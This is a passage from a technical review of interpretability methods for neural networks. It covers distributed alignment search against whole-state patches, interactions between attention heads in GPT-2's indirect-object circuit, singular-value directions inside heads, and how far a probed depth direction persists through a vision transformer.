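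Part of the gap between DAS and the simpler methods came from a bug. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They fixed the bug and reran those tasks on five models. The difference of means had scored 0.58 to 0.78 times as high as the whole-state patch, and after the fix it scored 0.96 to 0.98 times as high. The probes did about as well. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole-state patch.

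The ranking doesn't hold in this comparison, but the benchmark's main account of how a model works still does. Arora and colleagues used DAS to follow a negation through Pythia-1b, in sentences that begin with "No" or "The" and continue with "any" or "some". They found that the information moves from the first word to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patches show the same path. But DAS also gives an effect of 1.1 T to 1.4 T at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where the whole-state patch gives at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect there.

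### The 109.8% sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues looked for a direction that represents sentiment in film reviews. In Pythia-1.4b, the direction found by DAS scored 109.8% on a scale where 100% is the effect of changing the whole input. Directions found by the other methods scored between 63% and 74%, and a random direction scored 0.4%. Their code patched every position of a layer, and everything the model computes after that layer depends only on those activations, so patching the whole state would have scored exactly 100%.

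An excess of 9.8 points could come from the objective or from chance. The test set was small, and the published score is the highest over all layers, which favours lucky results. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code with three starting points and calculated 95% intervals that account for the choice of layer. For Pythia-1.4b they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval is consistent with both the published score and no excess.

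Results for the other six models ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%. Only one interval excluded 100%, and it was entirely below 100%. The 198.8% result, from Pythia-410m, had an interval of 91.9% to 271.0%, which included 100% only because of a small-sample correction. Tanyel and Ayvaz chose this type of interval after seeing the first run for that model, so its result remains doubtful.

The code also departed from usual practice by training this direction with patches at the adjective alone and then testing it at all positions. The objective therefore never rewarded a larger effect at the site where the published score was measured.

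Tigges and colleagues also report results that are better evidence of whether the DAS direction represents sentiment. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, it had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with both the probe direction and the difference of means, which are found without measuring the effect of a patch. For words at the two extremes of the DAS direction, GPT-4's classification as positive or negative matched the expected one in 86% of cases. In Pythia-1.4b, the direction learned from templates flipped 53.5% of answers on real film reviews.

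### What accuracy hides

In their study of Alpaca, Wu and colleagues found that interchange intervention accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task. They suggested that the patch had put the model "in a better state". A direction that pushes the output past the source run's value could produce the same pattern, because it also corrects cases where the model gets the source input wrong.

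Such a gain appears only when the whole-state patch still gets some pairs wrong. DAS exceeded T at the readout in 1,103 combinations, but it was significantly more accurate than the whole-state patch in only 555 of them. Inside the network, DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 sites and was significantly more accurate at 8,800 of them.

At the readout, the median accuracy of cross-entropy DAS was 0.96 to 1.00, depending on the model, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the squared error and 0.93 to 0.97 for the whole-state patch. A benchmark that ranks methods by accuracy would therefore put cross-entropy first, even though it produces the excess and the squared error comes closer to the model's own effect.

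RAVEL tests both whether a patch changes the target attribute of an entity and whether the entity's other attributes stay the same. A whole-state patch is bound to fail the second test because it copies all the attributes. It can still serve as a reference for the size of the effect on the target attribute, but not for how well a method isolates that attribute.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect together with the whole-state effect at the same site.

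1. Measure the whole-state effect in its best context, with an uncertainty interval. At a complete cut it equals T.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

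In each case, the researcher also repeats the learned patch with attention frozen. Once the best context is known, the check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. The table shows the check's results for the film review and a second sentence, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", with effects in units of T.

| Site | DAS | Whole state, best context | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
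|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12, second sentence | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 0.43 |

The whole-state effect is larger for "sweet" at layer 8 than for "cherished" at layer 10, although the direction's effect size alone would make "cherished" look more important. The last row shows that an off-route effect can be large without depending on attention.

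The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't establish whether the direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a ratio above 1, and the direction of w in the two-dimensional example has a ratio of exactly 1 even though it isn't the feature's direction. A ratio below 1 is also weak evidence, because the best context may include a second phrase that the learned patch doesn't change.

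The reference also understates the effect of a site whose information matters only in combination with several others, because it patches only the last token of each phrase and adds at most one other phrase. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested models without instruction tuning, and inside the network they trained only single directions. Their numbers apply to patching, not to steering or ablation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites evidence that the best directions for detecting a concept are nearly perpendicular to the best ones for steering, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

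The same comparison is useful when a direction has too small an effect. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) examines models that turn camera images into a robot's movements. Copying the whole state from a mirrored run carried 63% to 100% of the effect at the final state, depending on the model and dataset. The direction that encodes the target's position carried at most 4.8%, so nearly all of the effect on the robot's turn comes from the rest of the state.

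## What a whole-head or whole-layer patch mixes together

Patching a whole head or layer gives a useful reference for the size of an effect, but it copies every difference between the two runs at that site, so the effect can combine several features. The effect of patching a head also depends on the state of the rest of the network.

### Changing one attribute of a city

In RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, one task is to transfer the continent, and nothing else, from Tokyo to Paris. The source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city", and the patch acts on the residual stream at the last token of the city's name. If it transfers only the continent, then

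- "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia"
- "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French"

The Cause score is the percentage of prompts about the target attribute that get the source's answer. The Iso score (for "isolation") is the percentage of prompts about other attributes that keep the base's answer. RAVEL averages the two. A perfect transfer of the whole city would give a Cause score of 100% and an Iso score of 0%, for an average of 50%. A patch that did nothing would also average about 50%, so only a score above that is evidence that a method separates the attributes.

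The table gives averages for Llama2-7B over five entity types, both for entities and for prompt wordings that were absent from the methods' training data.

| What the researcher replaces | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Neurons chosen by a trained mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
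| DAS subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS subspace, also trained to keep the other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Patching the whole state scores below 50%, so it is worse than not patching. It changes attributes that should stay the same, and it often fails to change the target attribute, probably because later layers can still get information about the original city from other positions.

The learned subspaces do better, but a gain in one score came with a loss in the other. On new cities, ordinary DAS had a Cause score of 73.0% and an Iso score of 51.3%. Training it to leave the other attributes unchanged raised Iso to 89.8% but lowered Cause to 57.1%. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions, all much larger than a single direction, and the larger ones scored higher for most attributes. RAVEL is therefore evidence for patching part of the state, but not for patching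 a single direction.

Some attributes remained mixed even in the learned subspaces. Patching the DAS subspace for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time, perhaps because time-zone names such as "Asia/Shanghai" often begin with a continent. None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Since all five failed despite having different training objectives, the model itself may represent these attributes together. A city that moved to another country would normally change language too, so it isn't clear that a perfect method should separate country from language.

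### Two variables in one vector

The attributes in RAVEL are facts about an entity, but a vector can also hold several intermediate results of one computation. *MIB* tests this on multiple-choice questions. It hypothesizes that the model first works out the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up the letter at that position.

Suppose the base question has options A, B, C and D, with the fourth correct, and the source question has options W, X, Y and Z, with the second correct. A patch that transfers only the position should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the base question, while one that transfers the letter should make it answer "X". A whole-state patch gives the same result whichever variable the researcher is looking for, so it can't pass both tests at the same site.

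If both questions labelled their answers A to D, transferring either the position or the letter would give "B", so the whole-state patch would seem to confirm both hypotheses. To find out which variable a site holds, a researcher needs prompt pairs for which the two predictions differ.

In *MIB*, patching the whole state works at some layers but does poorly on average, because the same vector holds both variables. The table shows the interchange intervention accuracy of two finer methods on a set of school science questions, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

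| Method | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Letter, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Letter, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76% (88%) | 88% (94%) | 74% (84%) | 88% (99%) |
| Neurons chosen by a trained mask | 63% (80%) | 82% (99%) | 69% (82%) | 85% (100%) |

DAS does better on average, but for the letter, selecting ordinary coordinates works slightly better at the best layer. Leaving out the right coordinates can therefore separate two variables without any rotation.

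The carried digit in an addition is a harder case. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing only the carried 1 with 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS reached at most 65% on this variable in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. The low scores could mean that DAS missed the variable or that the models do not add by carrying.

### How a head's effect depends on the other heads

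Even if a head carried only one feature, its effect would still vary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare four runs of the model, in which the head and the rest of the network each start from either the clean or the corrupted prompt.

| | Head's output from the corrupted run | Head's output from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Rest starts from the corrupted prompt | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ |
| Rest starts from the clean prompt | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ |

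Y is the logit difference. Denoising the head changes the top row from Y₀₀ to Y₀₁, and noising it changes the bottom row from Y₁₁ to Y₁₀. This gives

- pure effect (denoising) = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀
- noising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀
- interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀)

so that noising effect = pure effect + interaction. The interaction measures how much more, or less, the head contributes when the rest of the network has the clean input.

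Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task (IOI). The corrupted prompts have the same sentence structure but different names, none of them repeated. The table shows five of the 144 heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, with heads and layers both numbered from zero.

| Head | Role in the task | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
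|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | Tells later heads which name to avoid | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Works against the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

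Inserting L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing that output from a clean run (noising) lowers it by only 0.294. For the name mover L9H6, the two tests give effects of opposite sign, so someone who used only noising would conclude that this head slightly harms the task.

L8H6 shows the opposite pattern. It affects the answer by directing the name movers, but the corrupted prompt contains different names, so they cannot copy the right one. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run therefore has almost no effect, while removing it from the clean run hurts the answer more than removing any other head. Ranking heads by their pure effect would miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

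How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts. On a grammar task where the prompts differ in one word, the correlation between the rankings was 0.996 in GPT-2 Small. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 with the new, unrepeated names. On a task about comparing years, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. A head's importance therefore depends partly on the comparison the researcher chose.

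### Why the interaction vanishes when later layers are linear

Suppose that switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the head's output by δ_M and the rest of the residual stream by δ_B. If the model's output were a linear function of the stream z, c + w · z, inserting the head's clean output would change the model's output by w · δ_M, whatever else the stream contained. Noising and denoising would then give the same effect, and the interaction between the head and the rest of the stream would be zero.

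Now suppose that the output is z², with a one-dimensional stream, and that the head and the rest each raise z by 1, from a starting value of 0. Denoising moves z from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. Noising moves it from 2 back to 1, so the output falls from 4 to 1, an effect of 3. The interaction is 2. In general,

interaction = δ_M · H δ_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four states. In the example, H is 2 and both changes are 1. The interaction is therefore small if the prompts are so similar that the head or the rest hardly changes, or if the later computation hardly curves between the four states.

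The heads in GPT-2 Small's last layer fit this account. Only one MLP, a normalisation and the conversion to logits follow them. The three last-layer heads in the IOI circuit have interactions of 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021, while L9H9, two layers earlier, has an interaction a hundred times as large.

The interaction vanishes under linearity, but it also vanishes when later layers process the two changes separately and add the results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in transformers compiled from short programs with Tracr, a tool that gives each program variable its own perpendicular subspace. In 99 of 129 of these models, no component had an interaction above 0.00001. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits because the right answer is known, but a method that works on them may fail on a trained model with large interactions.

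### Groups of heads and backups

Patched parts also interact, so the effects of single heads do not add up to the effect of a group. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads for IOI in GPT-2 Small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of these 26 heads with those from the corrupted run, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads, including these 26, lowered it by only 3.68.

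Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is gone, replacing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, because they then push towards the wrong name. The three results fit together as

3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52

where −2.52 is the interaction between the two groups. Patching all the heads is not a complete cut, since the token embeddings still come from the clean prompt and the MLPs still process them.

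Backup heads are a well-known example of such an interaction. They contribute little while the main heads work, but more when those heads are missing, so patching heads one at a time tends to miss them. Wang and colleagues found eight by removing the three name movers and then looking for other heads with a noticeable effect. The table shows how the noising effect changes for four of them when the name movers' outputs come from the corrupted run.

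| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

L10H2 becomes six times as important, and L11H2 changes from harmful to helpful. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have about the same effect either way, so they don't compensate for the loss, even though they copy the right name much as the name movers do. L9H0 could not change its output in response, because two of the name movers are in the same layer and the third is in the next. The two experiments are not identical, because Wang and colleagues had replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over many prompts.

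Removing a name mover has such a small effect partly because of backups, and partly because it also weakens a head that counteracts the name movers. L10H7 normally works against the right name, with a noising effect of −1.249, but its effect becomes +0.27 when the name movers are removed.

The same problem affects larger components. In a task where GPT-2 Small has to continue "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is ablated, so single ablations understate the pair's combined effect.

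Patching a group of components can also fail because a component outside the group is missing. In Wessel's task of continuing a pattern of arbitrary words, seven heads in Gemma 2-2B infer the rule and nine retrieve the word. Copying the outputs of all sixteen heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, but copying only the outputs of the nine retrieval heads raised it to 18%. The steering vector raised accuracy to 86%, but only to 13% after Wessel ablated the retrieval heads, so its effect depends on those heads too.

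### Layers and heads in the same model

Patching a layer's residual stream replaces the whole running sum of the model's components' outputs up to that point, while patching one head replaces a single term in that sum. Recent studies that patched both show how this difference affects comparisons between them.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied an 18-layer version of TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a value in a table from other rows of the table. They patched the heads that exchange information between columns, three in each layer. Replacing the whole residual stream recovered about 100% of the clean prediction at every layer. This would happen in any network, because all the information that reaches the output passes through the full layer, but they interpret it as a sign of a highly distributed representation.

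Patching single heads gave much smaller and less regular effects. On a table with 50 columns, head 0 recovered 13.2% at layer 5, its best layer. The largest effects of the other two heads were negative, −25.5% for head 1 at layer 17 and −18.5% for head 2 at layer 13. Inserting their clean outputs moved the prediction further from the clean value. The likely reason is that a late head's clean output no longer fits the corrupted state around it, which is an interaction in the sense of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. (The result for whole layers comes from a smaller table, so the percentages are not directly comparable.)

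A patch of intermediate size was more informative. On the smaller table, the value to predict was a × b + c, and the corruption changed b. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues replaced the combined output of the three heads for one group of columns at a time. In layers 0 to 4, patching the group for b recovered more than 100% of the clean prediction. Patching the group for the predicted value recovered almost nothing in the early layers, but about 100% by the last layer. This shows the information moving from the input to the prediction, which patching the whole layer cannot reveal.

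In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The base prompt contained the instruction and the source prompt did not. Rana patched the last position in 250 prompts and measured the change in the probability of the forbidden word. The model had obeyed the instruction in half the prompts and used the word in the other half.

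| What the researcher replaces | Change where the model obeyed | Change where it disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one of layers 0 to 17 | under 0.01 in size | under 0.01 in size |
| Residual stream after layer 24 or 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| Residual stream after layer 26 or 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |
| Attention output of any one layer | at most 0.10 in size | at most 0.10 in size |

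The largest increase, 0.38, comes from patching layer 27. This is the last layer, so the patch removes all of the instruction's influence and gives the average effect of leaving the instruction out. The small effects up to layer 25 are more informative. After those patches, the remaining layers could still read the instruction at other positions.

Attention may matter more than its low figure suggests, because several layers may each add part of the signal, and replacing one layer's attention output changes only that layer's part. Rana didn't patch the MLPs or single heads, but an estimate of each block's direct contribution to the output suggests that the MLPs matter. On prompts that strongly suggest the forbidden word, the last MLP raised that word's logit by 12.4 when the model disobeyed and by 9.7 when it obeyed. This difference may have begun in attention, though, because the MLP's input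 already includes the attention outputs.

A few heads from different layers can also matter more than one entire attention layer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied models that abandon correct answers when given a misleading hint, and reset attention to its state without the hint. Resetting the most effective single layer removed about half of the answer changes, on average over five models. Resetting eight selected heads, as described earlier, reversed 69% to 92% of them in three models. The two measures are not identical, but the results suggest that the mechanism spans several layers and uses only some of the heads in each.

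### What one head's output combines

A head's output depends on where the head attends and what it copies from there, and patching the output replaces both. Suppose that in the base run a head gives one position a weight of 0.1 and the value there is 2, so the position contributes 0.2. In the source run, the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, so the position contributes 2.0.

| What the researcher takes from the source run | Contribution | Change |
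|---|---|---|
| Weight and value (the head's output) | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Weight only | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Value only | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.2 |

The separate changes add up to 1.0, and the remaining 0.8 comes from their interaction inside the head. Gupta, Zhang and Jin exchanged attention patterns between two training stages of a model, replacing only the attention weights. This moved the effect of hints 61% to 73% of the way to its value at the other stage, so most of the difference in that effect depended on where the heads in the patched layers attended.

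The patched output also reaches all later components at once. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which excludes the effect on later attention by removing a head but keeping later heads' attention patterns unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz similarly froze attention in their patches.

*MIB* suggests how much is lost by keeping a head's routes together. It compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single connections between components. The score is 0 if a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour at every circuit size, and random circuits scored about 0.75. With attribution patching on IOI, circuits of components scored 0.38 in GPT-2 Small and 0.29 in Llama-3.1 8B, while circuits of connections scored 0.03 and 0.01. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, even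 those the task doesn't need.

### Directions inside a head

A head's output can also contain several features at once. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split heads into directions by applying a singular value decomposition to their weights. Once a head has computed its attention weights, it multiplies the weighted sum x of its inputs by a fixed matrix. The decomposition writes the result as

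head output = σ₁(x · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x · u₂)v₂ + …

Each term reads the input along one direction, u, scales the result by σ, and writes it along another direction, v. The v directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so replacing one coefficient σ(x · u) with its value from another run patches the head's output along a single direction, v. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 of these terms, plus one for a constant that the model adds.

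To find out which terms a task needs, Ahmad and colleagues give each term a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the term keeps its clean coefficient, at 0 it gets the corrupted one, and in between it gets a mixture of the two. They train the weights to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original, while penalizing their sum so that as few terms as possible stay clean. They apply similar weights to the matrices that determine attention and to the MLPs.

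On IOI, only a small subset of the directions in the name movers contributed meaningfully to the task. Ahmad and colleagues also found directions that consistently shift the output towards "he" or "she", and they could control the model's choice of pronoun by changing a single coefficient along them. They conclude that a head such as a name mover performs several overlapping functions, so a label for the whole head describes only part of what it does.

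Patching a whole head can hide these functions because the head's directions can have opposing effects that cancel, as those of p and q partly did in the two-unit network. A head could therefore contain two strong signals even if patching it has no effect.

Singular directions have an advantage over directions trained with DAS because the model's weights fix them before any patching, so training cannot rotate them towards a larger effect. Ahmad and colleagues use training only to select among these directions, with the aim of reproducing the model's own output rather than exceeding it. But a feature may be spread over several singular directions rather than lie along one. Ahmad and colleagues could not fully interpret some of the directions they found.

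*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies the decomposition to a head's activations instead of its weights. The resulting directions show how the head's output varies over a set of prompts, including variation unrelated to the task. The study therefore changes superficial features of the prompts and flags any dominant direction that shifts with them. To measure how heads work together, it ablates all 31 combinations of the five most selective heads. Testing every combination is feasible for five heads, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would have about 67 million.

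## How far a patched direction persists through later layers

Besides measuring how a patch changes the output, a researcher can follow the patched change through the network by reading the state at every later layer. If the change is still readable many layers later, the network seems to have passed it along. If it fades, later layers may have replaced it with a value they computed themselves, although a reading can also fade for other reasons.

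### Filling in the table

Suppose that the property of interest is how far each part of a photograph was from the camera. The experiment has five steps.

1. Train a linear probe at every layer to read the property. Let w_L be the weight vector of the probe at layer L.
2. Run the base and source inputs and record what each layer's probe reads.
3. Run the base input again and patch layer L along one direction d, which is w_L scaled to length 1.
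4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and read each later layer T with its own probe, w_T.
5. Divide the shift in the reading at T by the difference between the two unpatched runs at T.

This gives

persistence from L to T = (reading_patched − reading_base) / (reading_source − reading_base)

with all three readings taken at layer T. A persistence of 1 means that the later probe reads what it would read in the source run, and 0 means that it reads what it would have read without the patch. One patched run fills a whole row of the table, because the researcher can read every later layer in the same run.

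The first entry in each row, where T = L, is 1 by construction, because the probe at layer L measures only the component along d, and the patch has just set that component to its source value. This entry would be 1 even if the network did not use the direction at all.

### Distance in an image classifier

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) ran this experiment on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Its developers trained it to classify images and never gave it distances. The model cuts an image into 196 squares, which serve as tokens, and passes a vector of 768 numbers for each square through 12 layers.

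Sanghavi trained the probes on indoor photographs with measured distances. Each probe uses the vector of one square to predict the square's depth, meaning the average distance of the surfaces in it. The probe at layer 8 did best, with an average error of about 88 centimetres (0.0875 on a scale where 1 is 10 metres). Probes on a network with random weights had an error of about 107 centimetres. These probes can still use a square's position, since the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something closer than the top.

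For the patches, Sanghavi chose 20 pairs of images with the greatest contrast in depth. The paper uses "src" for the base run, which the patch changes, and "dst" for the run that supplies the values. The table gives the average persistence and leaves out the first entry of each row, which is always 1.

| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
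| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

Sanghavi concludes that the model partly re-derives depth at each layer. The values fall in later layers, whereas they would all stay near 1 if the residual stream merely carried the signal along. Sanghavi therefore argues that later layers must overwrite part of the signal and compute it again from the full state. Sanghavi also concludes that patches in the middle layers persist best, because a patch at layer 8 keeps 76% of its effect after one layer, while a patch at layer 1 keeps only 12%.

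How the layers compare depends on where the researcher measures the result. In the last column, persistence rises from 0.006 to 0.483, but a patch at layer 11 passes through only one more layer, while a patch at layer 1 passes through eleven. Mazaheri (2026) warns about this in experiments on language models in *Gathered, Not Admitted*. Measuring at a fixed late layer shows how well a change survives, while measuring at a fixed short distance from the patch shows whether the patch produced the change at all. After one layer, persistence is clearly higher for layer 8 than for layer 5 (0.764 against 0.535), but after four layers the two are almost equal (0.181 against 0.166).

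The low values for layer 1 may arise mostly because later layers are computing depth for the first time, rather than recomputing it. The probe's error was 0.113 at layer 0 and 0.108 at layer 3, no better than the best probes on random weights, so the model had probably computed little about depth by layer 1.

### Removing the same direction

Sanghavi also ablated the probe's direction by setting the component along it to zero at every square, then applied the same probe to the altered states. As a control, Sanghavi removed ten random directions, one at a time.

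| Layer | Error before | Probe's direction removed | Increase | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1127 | 0.2850 | 153% | 0.1228 |
| 5 | 0.0875 | 0.2291 | 162% | 0.0874 |
| 6 | 0.0878 | 0.1305 | 49% | 0.0892 |
| 8 | 0.0875 | 0.1601 | 83% | 0.0874 |
| 12 | 0.0992 | 0.2331 | 135% | 0.0992 |

Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49% to 165% across all 13 states (the embeddings and the outputs of the 12 layers). Sanghavi puts the effect of removing a random direction below 1%. That matches the figures for layers 5, 8 and 12, but those for layers 0 and 6 are about 9% and 2%. Sanghavi infers from the difference between the two kinds of ablation that the model concentrates depth in a single direction.

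The ablation is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the percentages. A linear probe predicts w · h + b, where b is a constant. Removing the component of h along w makes the first term zero, so the probe predicts b for every square, whatever the image shows. The error then depends on how close b is to the average depth. Sanghavi suggests that the error increases only slightly at layer 6 because the signal is spread over several directions, but a value of b close to the average depth would also keep the increase small.

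Sanghavi also removed the component in steps of 10% and found that the error changed smoothly. The paper takes this as evidence that the probe's direction is not arbitrary, but with a fraction α removed, the prediction is (1 − α)(w · h) + b, which changes smoothly with α for any probe direction.

To find out whether the information is gone, a researcher has to train a new probe on the ablated states. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this in small models that track a running state, such as bracket nesting depth. After one direction was removed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang explains this with the example of a state that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the first probe reads only the first number, removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number.

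Jiang did not test distances in images, so a refitted depth probe might do worse. But other directions at layer L may also carry a second copy of the information, which would matter for persistence because a patch along d leaves those directions at their base values, and a later probe can read the information from them.

### Persistence as a ratio

To first order, the persistence of a patch has a simple formula. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, which *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) writes as

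h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, describes what the layer does to a small change in the state. The skip connection contributes the identity matrix, which passes the change on as it is, and f_ℓ contributes the rest. If J is the product of the Jacobians from layer L to layer T, a small change v at layer L becomes approximately Jv at layer T.

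Let Δ_L be the difference between the source and base states at layer L. The patch adds d(d · Δ_L) to the base state, so it changes the later reading by about (w_T · J d)(d · Δ_L). Replacing the whole state at L would change the reading by about w_T · J Δ_L. The constant b cancels in both cases. Dividing the first change by the second gives

persistence ≈ (w_T · J d)(d · Δ_L) / (w_T · J Δ_L)

In the numerator, d · Δ_L measures how much of the difference between the runs the patch transfers, and w_T · J d measures how strongly the later probe responds to a change along d. When the patch covers several positions, J also includes what attention moves between them, and the numerator and denominator both become sums over those positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the same kind of sum for the effect on the output.

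Patching a whole layer gives a persistence of exactly 1, because later layers depend on the input only through that layer and so all take on their source states. In ViT-B/16, this requires patching all 196 image squares and the extra position the model uses for classification. The result holds for any network and any probe, however much the later layers compute.

Since the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, the shortfall from 1 is the share that the other directions at layer L supply:

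1 − persistence ≈ w_T · J(Δ_L − d(d · Δ_L)) / (w_T · J Δ_L)

In Sanghavi's experiment, the persistence of 0.764 from layer 8 to layer 9 means that the other directions at layer 8 supply about 24% of the difference the probe measures at layer 9. From layer 1 to layer 2, the other directions at layer 1 supply about 88%. These shares would be the same whether the later layer built something new from those directions or passed them on.

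The formula has the same form as the ratio of one direction's effect on the output to the whole state's effect, with a probe reading in place of the log odds and Jᵀw_T in place of the gradient. Persistence can therefore be above 1 or below 0. Even a persistence of exactly 1 doesn't prove that the change passed through unaltered, because the contributions of the other directions can cancel.

The formula is approximate for large changes, and the pairs with the greatest contrast in depth produce large changes. But choosing them avoids the distorted ratios that pairs with nearly equal readings would give.

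### A reading that fades although nothing changes

The reading can fade even when the layers between L and T do nothing, as a two-dimensional example shows. In this case J is the identity matrix. Suppose the two runs differ by Δ_L = (1, 1), the probe at layer L reads along d = (1, 0), and the probe at layer T reads along w_T = (0.6, 0.8).

| What the researcher patches at L | Change in the state at T | Change in the reading at T | Persistence |
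|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Direction (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) | (0.84, 1.12) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Whole state | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |

The patch along (1, 0) reaches layer T at full size, but its persistence is only 0.43 because the reading direction has turned by 53 degrees. More than half of the probe's reading at T comes from the second coordinate, which still has its base value. Patching along the later probe's direction instead would have given a persistence of 1 in the same network.

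Jiang's state with two copies of y shows how two probes can differ in this way. If both coordinates always hold y, a probe can predict y perfectly from the first coordinate alone, or from 0.43 times the first plus 0.57 times the second. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, so separately trained probes may find different ones.

Suppose instead that the reading direction stays at (1, 0) and a later layer rebuilds the first coordinate by keeping 43% of its old value and adding 57% of the second coordinate. The patch along (1, 0) then raises the first coordinate by 0.43 at layer T, and replacing the whole state raises it by 1. Persistence is again 0.43, so we can't tell from this number alone whether a network rebuilds its signal or leaves it untouched.

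### How much directions turn in real models

Directions in language models often turn a lot from layer to layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. For each concept and model, Henry took the range of layers around a peak in how clearly the concept's two classes separate, and compared the directions at its start and end. The average cosine similarity was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees, and the similarity was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations. Noise in the estimates alone would have lowered the similarity only to about 0.97.

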